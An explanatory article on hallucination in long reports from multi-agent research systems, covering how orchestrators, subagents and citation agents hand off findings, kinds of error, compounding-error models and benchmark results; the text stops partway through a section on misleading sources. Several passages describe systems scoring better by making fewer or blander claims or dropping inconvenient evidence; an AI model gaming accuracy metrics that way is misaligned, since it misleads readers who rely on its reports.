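# Hallucination in long reports written by multi-agent research systems, and what dividing the work between agents does to it

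## How a multi-agent research system produces a report, and what counts as a hallucination

A multi-agent research system is software in which several language models work on separate parts of one question, search the web or a private collection of files, and together produce a report with citations. The report may contain errors that are hard to see. It can give a figure that none of its sources contain, or cite a real source for a sentence which that source doesn't support. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers.

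Dividing the work changes where these errors come from. No model in the system has read everything, so each depends on what the others pass along.

### From request to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature as it was in June of that year. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The agent runs a search, reads the results, decides what to do next, and continues until it judges the task done. Each agent has its own context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (short pieces of words).

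Suppose evaluators studied a programme that helps patients after they leave hospital. Readmissions fell by 12% in two of the five hospitals that ran the programme and did not fall in the other three. A hospital manager who has never heard of this evaluation asks a research system whether such programmes work.

The request goes first to the orchestrator, the agent that divides the question and assigns the parts. Anthropic calls it the lead agent. It plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside the context window, because the system truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens. Then it creates subagents, each with one part of the question. Every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Chiao (2025), in a Chinese translation of Anthropic's post, reproduces the lead agent's prompt in English. The prompt contains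 instructions to decide whether a question calls for several perspectives on one issue, separate inquiries into independent sub-questions, or a single lookup, and to use three subagents by default. For the hospital manager's question, the lead agent might assign one subagent to research measured effects on readmissions, another to research costs, and a third to research staffing.

The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context. After each search, they look for gaps in the results and refine the next query. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki that summarises and quotes Anthropic's published prompts, a subagent is instructed to open promising pages in full instead of relying on search snippets, and to report doubts about a source alongside the facts it took from it. Suppose the first subagent finds the evaluation, a forty-page document, and reads it.

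The subagent sends back a much shorter text. This passing of text from one agent to another is the handoff. The shortening is deliberate, as Anthropic describes search as compression, with subagents condensing what they found for the lead. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, Claude Code, a subagent there also works in its own context and "returns only the summary". In the hospital case, the forty pages might arrive as a single line, "one evaluation found 12% fewer readmissions in two of five hospitals". The lead hasn't read the evaluation, so if the line came back without its last five words, nothing else in the lead's context would reveal the loss. To discover it, the lead would have to look again or send another subagent.

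In the system Anthropic described, subagents cannot coordinate with or correct one another while they run. The lead agent cannot steer them during that time, and it waits for the whole batch to finish. The subagent researching costs would therefore complete its search without the information that the benefit appeared in only two hospitals. For some kinds of output, Anthropic recommends that the subagent save its full work to external storage and pass the lead a reference to it instead of a summary. The company says this prevents information loss when work passes through several stages.

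Once the findings are in, the lead decides whether they suffice. If they don't, it changes its strategy or creates more subagents, and the loop runs again. When it has enough it writes the report. (The writer is the agent that turns collected findings into a report, and in Anthropic's system the orchestrator does that job too. The prompt that Chiao reproduces gives the lead both planning and final writing.)

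After the report is written, a separate citation agent receives it along with the documents and works out where citations belong. According to jc-aiwiki, the lead agent writes its draft without citations, and the citation agent may add them but may not change the wording. The system compares the returned text with the original, including the spaces, and rejects it if anything else has changed. This rule stops the citation agent from rewriting a sound sentence. It also means that when the agent finds no support for a sentence, it can only leave the sentence uncited or attach the document that seems to fit best. Anthropic writes that the citation step ensures proper attribution for all claims, but its post doesn't report any measurement of citation accuracy.

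### Single agents and fixed pipelines

A research system can also use a single agent. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* shows developers how to build both single-agent and multi-agent versions. A single agent plans, searches, reads and writes in one context, so the forty-page evaluation can still be there when the model writes its sentence about it. But all the material has to fit in that one limited context, and the searches tend to run one after another. These limits are a large part of why Anthropic chose a multi-agent system, which it reports did better than a single agent on its own internal test.

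A fixed pipeline also differs in that its code, rather than a model, decides the next step. A separate Anthropic engineering post calls systems "workflows" if their models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and "agents" if the model directs its own process. The simplest pipeline is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches the passages most similar to the user's question and a model writes an answer from them. Given the manager's question, a simple RAG pipeline might fetch the paragraph containing the 12% figure and miss a table two pages later that lists all five hospitals. The model in this pipeline has no step at which it could find the gap and search again, whereas an agent could do so, though it might not.

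The categories overlap in practice. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of such systems, identifies four components common to them: planning the queries, acquiring information, managing memory, and generating the answer. It also separates parallel planning, in which the system writes all the sub-questions at once, from sequential planning, in which each new question builds on earlier results. Anthropic's system does both, since the subagents in a batch work in parallel and the lead agent can plan the next batch from their results. Its last step is fixed, since the citation pass always follows the draft.

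### True of the world, or supported by the evidence

"Hallucination" has two common meanings. It can be a failure of factuality, which is agreement with the world, or of faithfulness, which is agreement with the evidence the model was given. The distinction matters for a report with citations because a statement can meet one standard and fail the other. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, gives the example of a model summarising a passage which states that water has a smell. If the model writes that water is odourless, the statement is true but is still a hallucination with respect to the passage.

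Suppose the evaluators made an arithmetic error, and readmissions in those two hospitals actually fell by 8% rather than the 12% they reported. A report that repeats the 12% figure is faithful to its source but false. If the report instead says 8% without support in the gathered documents, the claim is true but unfaithful, and a reader who follows the citation will find that it doesn't match.

Papers define hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to the source text, and uses factuality to mean agreement with world knowledge. It notes that some earlier work judged factuality against the source text, which makes factuality and faithfulness identical. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts unfaithfulness and factual error as two types of hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of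 hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field hasn't settled its categories, which seems right.

For research systems, it is most useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a claim that is false or that the evidence the system gathered does not support. A claim is a single statement that somebody could check on its own. Most measurement concentrates on whether the evidence supports a claim, because that means comparing a sentence with a finite set of documents, whereas checking whether the claim is true may mean redoing the evaluators' study.

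Individual benchmarks use narrower definitions that differ from one another, so their numbers may not be comparable. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tests models in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code, counts output as a hallucination only if it isn't grounded, meaning that neither what the model learned in training nor the documents in its context support it. The paper explicitly excludes cases in which the system retrieved the wrong documents, learned from stale data or reasoned badly. Under this definition, a model that faithfully repeats the evaluators' arithmetic slip has not hallucinated. Because what a model learned in training is hard to inspect, *HalluHard* tests grounding through citations in three of the four domains. It instructs the model to cite a source for each factual claim, then checks whether the source exists and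 supports what the model wrote.

### Fabrication, misattribution, overclaiming and omission

A claim is a fabrication when nothing in the gathered evidence supports it. If the report on the hospital programme states that it saved each hospital $400,000 a year, and no document that any subagent retrieved gives a savings figure, the writer has fabricated the claim. The claim might happen to be true, but the manager has no way to trace it.

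In a misattribution, the cited source does not support the claim, though another source may. Suppose the report correctly states that readmissions fell by 12% in two of five hospitals, but cites a leaflet about staffing. The system retrieved the evaluation that contains this finding, but the citation agent attached the leaflet instead.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, distinguish misattribution from fabrication by checking each cited claim in up to two rounds. They first compare the claim with the documents it cites. If those don't support it, they compare it with everything the system retrieved. The error is a misattribution if something there supports the claim, and a fabrication if nothing does. This method requires a record of what the system read, which the final report doesn't provide. For commercial products, the team had to reconstruct that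 record from what the web interfaces displayed.

Misattribution is easy to miss because the source is often real and on the right subject. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that a benchmark called SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited a real paper and gave the paper's details correctly, but that paper requires the benchmark's answers not to change over time. On research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support the content of 29.5% of claims. That last figure mixes misattributions with fabrications, because Fan and colleagues don't look for support in the other documents the model retrieved.

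Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence warrants. "The programme cuts hospital readmissions by 12%" is an overclaim because it presents a result from two hospitals as a general property of the programme. The number and source are correct, so a hurried checker who looks for "12%" in the evaluation will find it. "The programme would cut readmissions in most hospitals" overclaims in the same way, but contains no number to look up. The scheme of Zhan and colleagues has no separate class for overclaiming. If their checker detects an overclaim, it will count the claim as unsupported, most likely as a fabrication; otherwise the claim passes.

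An omission occurs when the report leaves out evidence the system gathered that would change or qualify a conclusion. Unlike other hallucinations, it may not involve a false or unsupported sentence. Suppose a report states, accurately and with full support, that "At two hospitals, readmissions fell by 12% after the programme began." A manager who reads this will probably think the programme works, and would reconsider on learning that three other hospitals ran it and saw no fall. This is an omission only if an agent retrieved the result from those three hospitals. If none did, the failure was in the search.

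Zhan and colleagues have a measure that comes close to omission, though they frame it as a failure to prioritise the best evidence among the noise. They sort retrieved passages into clusters by meaning and rank the clusters by relevance to the question, with 1 as the top rank. A cluster that the agent ignored receives a penalty:

penalty = (size of the cluster × number of lower-ranked clusters the agent did use) ÷ rank of the cluster

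If the agent ignored a cluster of six passages about the three unsuccessful hospitals, ranked second for relevance, while using three less relevant clusters, the penalty would be 6 × 3 ÷ 2 = 9. If the same cluster ranked sixth, the penalty would be 6 × 3 ÷ 6 = 3. The score is the sum of the penalties divided by the worst possible total, so it falls between 0 and 1.

The measure can easily miss the omission in the hospital case. A cluster counts as used as soon as one of its passages supports a claim. Passages about all five hospitals resemble one another and may well land in the same cluster. The whole cluster would then count as used because of the sentence about the two successes, and the score would not penalize the report for leaving out the three failures. The score also doesn't distinguish ignored passages that would have altered the conclusion from those that would merely have repeated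 it.

### Counting unsupported claims

The basic measure of hallucination in a long text is a proportion:

hallucination rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims

To compute the hallucination rate, a checker splits the report into claims, compares each with the evidence, and calculates the share that the evidence doesn't support. The checker is usually a language model too, and it makes mistakes. A report with 200 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, has a rate of 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. A reader who checks ten of those 200 claims at random has about a 59% chance of missing all ten unsupported ones.

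Published hallucination rates aren't directly comparable, because studies define "all claims" differently. Fan and colleagues count only claims that come with a reference, so uncited claims don't affect their rate. Zhan and colleagues divide the number of fabricated and misattributed claims by a total that includes claims from the agent's intermediate summaries as well as the final report.

The rate also weights every claim equally, so an unsupported founding date for the hospital raises it as much as an unsupported answer to the manager's question.

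Omissions barely affect a report's score. If the 200-claim report left out the three hospitals where nothing improved, for example, its score would hardly change.

| Revision | Unsupported claims | All claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 5.00% |
| Add the missing result from the three hospitals | 10 | 201 | 4.98% |
| Add 50 well-supported background claims instead | 10 | 250 | 4.00% |
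| Delete the 10 unsupported claims and add nothing | 0 | 190 | 0.00% |

The one revision that would change the manager's decision improves the score by about 0.025 percentage points, while padding improves it by about forty times as much. The last row is the most troubling, because a report can reach a perfect score and still mislead its reader about the programme. A developer who optimised for this rate alone would have good reason to build a system that writes supported but uninformative sentences.

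Fan and colleagues point out that a model can look more accurate by making fewer and less informative claims, so they sample a fixed number of claims, up to five, from each response. This keeps long and short answers comparable, but it can't detect a missing claim because the sample comes only from what the model wrote. Anthropic's own evaluation addresses omissions more directly by scoring factual accuracy, citation accuracy and completeness separately. But completeness there means covering every aspect the user requested, so a report that covers effects, costs and staffing could count as complete even if the part on effects leaves out the three hospitals.

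Fan and colleagues tested models with web search on questions chosen to be difficult, and measured an average hallucination rate of 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Hallucination therefore remained a large problem even with search access. These rates don't measure how often a multi-agent report goes wrong, because the test put single models in conversation, the averages include a coding domain scored by whole responses instead of claims, and newer models have since replaced both.

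## When errors grow and when they shrink along a chain of agents

Each agent that handles a finding on its way to the report can introduce errors or correct them. A longer chain therefore doesn't necessarily produce a worse report, despite a well-known argument that it must.

### The compounding argument

If each step is right with probability 1 − e, the chance that n steps are all right is

P(all right) = (1 − e)^n

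Suppose the finding about the two hospitals goes through four steps on its way to the manager: reading, summarising, merging and writing up. If each step garbles the finding 5% of the time, the probability that it arrives intact is 0.95^4, or about 81%. With ten such steps, the probability would be about 60%.

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument famous as a case against language models in general. A language model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text it continues from. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside falls exponentially with length. He still held this view in September 2025, when he told a New York University seminar that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's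 *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that nothing corrects a mistake once it has happened. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption".

The formula gives the chance that a report contains no errors at all. If each claim in a 200-claim report has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the report is free of errors only 13% of the time, but on average it contains just two wrong claims. The 13% matters to a reader who needs every claim to be correct. The hospital manager mostly needs the claim about readmissions to be correct, and the chance of that is 99%.

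### The dispute over the formula

The same arithmetic can support an optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write p for the accuracy of one step and solve for H, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising accuracy to 99.9% increases that tenfold, to about 693 steps. The improvement is less than one percentage point and might barely show up in a short test. Sinha and colleagues adopt both of LeCun's assumptions for this calculation, which they say is only illustrative, and then test whether real models behave that way.

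Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems that include a checker. When a model writes a mathematical proof, for example, a program can reject an invalid step and the model can try again. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, where a system that is off track has some chance of recovering at each step. The post sets out the experiment but has no results yet.

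A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* raises another objection, about what "off track" means. They grant that generated text drifts away from the kind of text a model learned from, but deny that this alone makes it incoherent or false. For example, a report can be unlike anything in the training data and still give the correct hospital figures.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that some tokens are much riskier than others. A small number of key tokens carry the facts, the logic and the links to earlier text, while the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and context. They give the two groups separate error rates:

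P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among the n tokens, and e_non shrinks towards zero as the context builds up. In "two of five hospitals", "two" and "five" would be key tokens and "of" would not.

How reliability changes with length then depends on how fast k, the number of key tokens, grows with n, the total number of tokens. If k stops growing once a text has settled its main facts, reliability stops falling. If k grows with the square root or the logarithm of n, reliability falls more slowly than exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of these patterns, but a measurement they rely on, that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, doesn't establish any of them. If the share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still falls exponentially, though more slowly than if every token were a key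 token. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, a text of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about 40% of the time, and a text of 10,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time.

They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. In a long report with citations, key tokens probably keep appearing throughout, since every new claim has its own figure and source.

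The point about clustering seems stronger. A badly chosen synonym usually does no further damage, whereas a wrong key token can commit the model to a false claim that the next sentences develop fluently. If a writer wrongly states that the programme works in every hospital, it may well go on to discuss how quickly to extend it.

Errors that depend on one another can also make long outputs worse than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) used repetitive tasks in which every output had one correct value, and found that errors accumulated faster than independent ones would. Accuracy typically began to fall more steeply at lengths between about 10 and 300. Models can attend to 100,000 tokens or more, so a shortage of context was not the main cause. The paper represents the effect as a coupling between every pair of positions, which lets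 a small error in one place spread to others. When the couplings are set to zero, accuracy follows the ordinary exponential formula.

### A model in which agents also repair

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent takes only one more term. Let x be the share of claims that are wrong when a draft reaches an agent. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of the wrong claims and spoils a share c of the right ones. The share that is wrong afterwards is

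x′ = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)c

The first term represents wrong claims that the agent missed, and the second represents right claims that it damaged. As a hypothetical example, suppose r is 0.20, c is 0.02, and two drafts pass through four agents.

| Agents so far | Draft that starts 5% wrong | Draft that starts 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 19.0% |
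| 4 | 7.6% | 16.8% |

The same four agents make the good draft worse and the bad draft better. If each draft has 200 claims, the good one starts with 10 wrong and the bad one with 60. In the good draft, the first agent corrects 2 of the 10 wrong claims but introduces errors into about 4 of the 190 correct ones, so the number wrong rises to about 12. In the bad draft, it corrects 12 of the 60 wrong claims and introduces errors into about 3 of the 140 correct ones, so the number wrong falls to about 51.

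Both drafts are heading for the level at which repairs and damage balance, which is

c ÷ (c + r) = 0.02 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 9.1%

Each agent closes 22% of the remaining gap between the draft's error rate and 9.1%. Adding any number of agents will therefore make a draft worse if its error rate starts below 9.1% and better if it starts above.

The compounding argument is the special case in which the repair rate r is zero. The share of claims that are right is then multiplied by 1 − c at every stage and approaches zero. If r is above zero, the share levels off at a value that depends only on the ratio of c to r, so halving c and doubling r lead to the same final error rate, about 4.8%.

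Avoiding damage matters a great deal when a draft is already good. A draft that is 5% wrong has nineteen right claims for every wrong one, so an agent improves it only if the share of wrong claims it repairs (r) is more than nineteen times the share of right claims it spoils (c). An agent that spoils 2% of the right claims would have to repair 38% of the wrong ones to break even. This is a reason to be wary of adding a general "improve this report" step to a system whose drafts are mostly sound.

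The model treats all claims alike, but agents can repair only the errors they can detect. If a subagent's summary omits the words "in two of five hospitals", r is close to zero for that claim unless a later agent checks the evaluation itself. So r depends as much on what information an agent can see as on how capable it is.

### Why one mistake makes another more likely

The spoiling rate c is also unlikely to stay constant, because language models continue from their own text, including its mistakes. A model is trained mostly to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it partly wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that the usual kind of test for how well a model predicts text misses the resulting build-up of errors. Scores on such a test correlated at 0.9997 with the average error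 per step, but only at 0.40 with a measure of the error that accumulates as the model continues its own output.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described the effect in factual answers. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one more false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so both could often reject false claims they had written to support an earlier answer. Those models are old now, but the result suggests that a checker that sees a claim without the surrounding argument may do better than the writer did.

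Sinha and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using a task that should be difficult only because of its length. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, answered without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run continued.

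That fall could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the text's length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect over 100 turns on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but these models still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes.

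The Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to reason before answering, kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning, which may explain why.

Telling models to check their earlier work helped some of them in the early turns, but the checking used up their context sooner. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped much more, but this works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. A research agent that deleted its history this way might discard the results from the three hospitals where nothing improved.

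Self-conditioning makes an imperfect run worse but doesn't change the chance of a perfect one, which depends only on how often the model errs while its history is still clean. The repair-and-spoil model can show this if the spoil rate c rises with the share of wrong claims x. Suppose, again as an illustration, that c is 2% when no claims are wrong and rises by two percentage points for every ten points of x. With r still at 0.20, the share of wrong claims now settles at about 27% instead of 9%.

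It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to research agents. A lead agent is supposed to use its subagents' findings as evidence, so a model that has learned to disregard its own earlier answers may still build on a subagent's false finding. The type of step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models stayed accurate when they wrote out a counter and increased it by one at each step, whereas models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had failed to keep a running total. The paper attributes the difference to the running total's harder steps, which each required a lookup and a two-digit addition. It also contrasts the written counter with an earlier experiment, in which models made errors over 196 tool calls when they had to keep track of the round number without writing it down. This might support restating a qualifier such as "in two of five hospitals"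 at every handoff, though none of these experiments involved writing a report.

Evidence from more realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping task) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They warn that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

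Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, examined 225 runs of a multi-agent system for industrial maintenance. They define a hallucination as any step that departs from the evidence so far, the task's requirements or the agent's assigned role, which is broader than most definitions. Among runs with a hallucination, 48.7% had more than one type. Errors leading to further errors could explain this, but so could some tasks being harder than others.

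### Scores across 500 chains of agents

In June 2026, researchers published an experiment that tracked hallucination from agent to agent. They ran 500 chains, which they call cascades, half with two agents and half with three. The agents were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and they answered prompts on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The researchers scored all 1,250 responses.

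The researchers extracted the claims from each response and gave them a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which combines a comparison with reference material and a language model's judgement. They measured factual accuracy separately, as agreement with verified reference facts. Their amplification factor is the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means the score fell.

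| Chain | Score, first agent | Score, last agent | Amplification factor | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

If these scores measure what they appear to measure, the simple compounding argument doesn't hold for such chains. The score fell by about a third over three agents, although accuracy also fell slightly. Unlike agents in many research systems, each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written, so it could restore a detail that the previous one had dropped. The lead agent in Anthropic's system cannot do this from a subagent's summary alone.

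The score is also open to doubt. It is not the share of claims that are wrong, since a first-agent score of 0.42 goes with an accuracy of 0.79. Because part of the score comes from similarity to reference text, it could fall when an answer becomes more generic. "Programmes of this kind can reduce readmissions" would resemble many sentences in a reference work and be hard to fault, but it would be of little use to the hospital manager. The researchers observe that later agents sometimes dropped valid details or substituted safer, less informative statements. Ratings of response quality also fell by an average of 0.017 at each handoff. Both findings are compatible with blander text, but without a direct measure of how specific the answers were, we cannot tell how much of the fall in the score it explains.

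The fall along the chain could also be partly due to differences between the models. The published averages imply that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. LLaMA's average score matches the third agent's average to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average of all the first agents.

A comparison of all six possible orders helps to separate the effect of the chain's length from the effect of which model writes last. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. It scored 0.42 when it went first, so somewhat more than half of the fall remains when the first and last scores both come from GPT-5.3. With GPT-5.3 last, accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791, about the same as when it answered first. The small loss of accuracy in the main experiment may have come from LLaMA writing the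 final version, not from the length of the chain.

The researchers also matched claims between consecutive agents. They classed 35.2% of the transitions as corrected, 19.4% as weakened hallucinations, 21.3% as preserved and 7.3% as amplified. Another 11.4% were deletions, and in 3.8% an agent had spoiled or needlessly removed a claim that was right. These figures can't supply both r and c, because the denominator for c must include right claims that stayed right, and the list has no category for them. The classification also relies on changes in the same hallucination score, so it can't independently confirm that the corrections were real.

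The chain isn't clearly better than simpler methods. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, so part of the improvement doesn't require a second model. A single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain in two comparisons, scoring 0.815 and 0.798, but its hallucination score was also higher. The retrieval system might be the better choice for a research report, where accuracy about sources matters most.

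The answers were also short, averaging under 700 tokens for input and output together, and the main chains did not search for or cite sources. Average scores varied by topic from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than the drop from the first agent to the third.

The researchers' equation for the score has the same form as the repair-and-spoil model, with each value equal to a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. If the multiple is below 1, the score should fall by less at each stage and then level off. In the three-agent chains it fell by about 0.071 at the second agent and 0.079 at the third, so it was not yet levelling off, perhaps because a different model took over each time. Longer chains would be a better test, and the design included chains of five and seven agents, as well as chains with errors planted in early outputs. The results section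 gives no separate figures for either, so it is unclear whether scores keep falling after the third agent and how often a planted error survives. Another group has studied the second question in a financial pipeline.

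## Errors that begin in planning, searching and reading

A report can go wrong before any agent starts writing. If the orchestrator leaves a condition out of a sub-question, or a subagent opens the wrong page, the report will mislead even if the writer summarises the findings faithfully and cites them correctly. Checking the finished text against its sources won't reveal much about these errors, so researchers who want to find them have to examine the whole run, including the plans, searches and notes.

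### What DeepHalluBench measures

Zhan and colleagues' test for fabrication and misattribution is part of DeepHalluBench, their larger audit of such runs. The audit treats a run as a repeated cycle of planning, searching and summarising, and checks for four types of hallucination. An intent hallucination is a plan that misses part of the user's request or departs from it. A noise-induced hallucination is a failure to use relevant evidence the agent has retrieved. Grounding hallucinations are fabrications and misattributions, and a propagation hallucination is a later action that builds on an earlier hallucination. Only grounding hallucinations are unsupported claims, but the other three types can lead to them.

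A language model first splits the user's question into separate restrictions, the agent's plans into actions, and its notes and final report into claims. Suppose a subagent writes, "I found an evaluation that reports 12% fewer readmissions in two of five hospitals, so next I need cost figures." The audit would record one claim about readmissions and one action, "search for cost figures". The audit then compares claims with documents, and actions with the user's question and the agent's earlier findings.

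The splitting instructions tell the model to discard speculative statements, such as those containing "may" or "likely". The model therefore drops a sentence like "the programme would likely work in most hospitals" before anyone checks it, and a system is not penalised for an unsupported guess if the writer hedges it.

Zhan and colleagues chose the questions because they provoke hallucination. They ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate questions from three existing collections and kept the 25 from each collection that produced the most hallucination on average. They then added 25 questions that have no answer, made by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question. Half of the resulting 100 questions ask for a report or other open-ended answer, and half ask for a short one.

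They tested six systems, five of them commercial products and one an open-source system from Salesforce.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglect of evidence (0 to 1) | Restrictions ignored | Actions off course | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
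| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

(Grok's web interface doesn't show its plans, so the last three columns are empty.)

On a stress test, the systems fabricated about 10 to 15% of claims and misattributed about 7 to 21%, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. The ranking of the systems is also uncertain, because their fabrication rates differ by only a few points and the claim checker was right just 87.3% of the time on scientific claims, compared with 95.2% on a collection of general ones. The checker was also instructed to treat ambiguous cases as supported, which would make the rates too low.

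Two annotators also audited 20 runs by hand, and the team revised the evaluator's instructions after each of three rounds. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 4%. The team seems to have used the same 20 runs throughout, so the final figure may be lower than it would be on new runs.

### Dropped restrictions and drifting searches

Suppose the hospital manager had asked only about small hospitals, but the orchestrator left that out and told a subagent to "find measured effects on readmissions". The subagent returns the evaluation of five hospitals, and the writer reports it accurately. If the two hospitals that improved were both large, the manager will have received a correct answer about hospitals of any size instead of an answer about small ones.

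DeepHalluBench measures ignored restrictions by estimating which restrictions each action addresses and counting those that no action addresses. OpenAI's system ignored 4.2% of restrictions and Salesforce's ignored 28.5%. The measure is rough because it relies on similarity of wording and meaning, so a general search about hospitals might get credit for addressing "small hospitals".

One way to answer an unanswerable question is to ignore its impossible restriction. Gemini rejected none of the 25 unanswerable questions, although each system had two attempts and needed only one success. Salesforce's system rejected 80% of them and Qwen's 72%, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable short questions correctly. Their refusals therefore don't show that they noticed the impossible restriction, since they may have just given up easily.

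In Zhan and colleagues' audit, at most 3.9% of any system's actions departed from the request. Drift looks far more common when whole runs are counted. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used GPT-5 to judge 100 runs from each of two report-writing systems. It judged that 51 runs of Open Deep Research had drifted from the original request, compared with 7 of Step Deep Research. Both studies can be right. Zhan and colleagues' runs had about 155 actions each, so a 2% rate would mean about three off-course actions per run, and Yu and colleagues also count reports that break the user's formatting instructions. Yu and colleagues' two systems ran on different models, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

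A search can also start in the wrong direction. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. A bad choice of search direction accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test built around facts that are hard to find on the web. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the figure was only about 6%, and more runs failed when the agent put the answer together. Yu and colleagues found the same contrast with two other models. Poor queries affected 47 of 100 BrowseComp tasks for one model and 41 for the other, but only 3 GAIA tasks for each. Planning and searching seem to matter most when the evidence is hard to find.

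Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, traced one such failure step by step. The question described a snooker match by several conditions, including the number of high breaks by each player and the year the loser turned professional. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all of them, and most of its later searches were about that match. For the condition about the loser, it used the year the winner had turned professional, and it never went back to look for another match. If an orchestrator settled on the wrong match before assigning the work, every subagent would collect details about that match.

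### Misleading sources

Even a well-aimed search can find a page that is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested how research systems handle misleading documents, using a framework called MisKnow-Agent. They drew on a collection of 5,933 such documents and made them available to systems working on 100 report-writing tasks. The main experiments used two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A smaller set of experiments used Gemini Deep Research.

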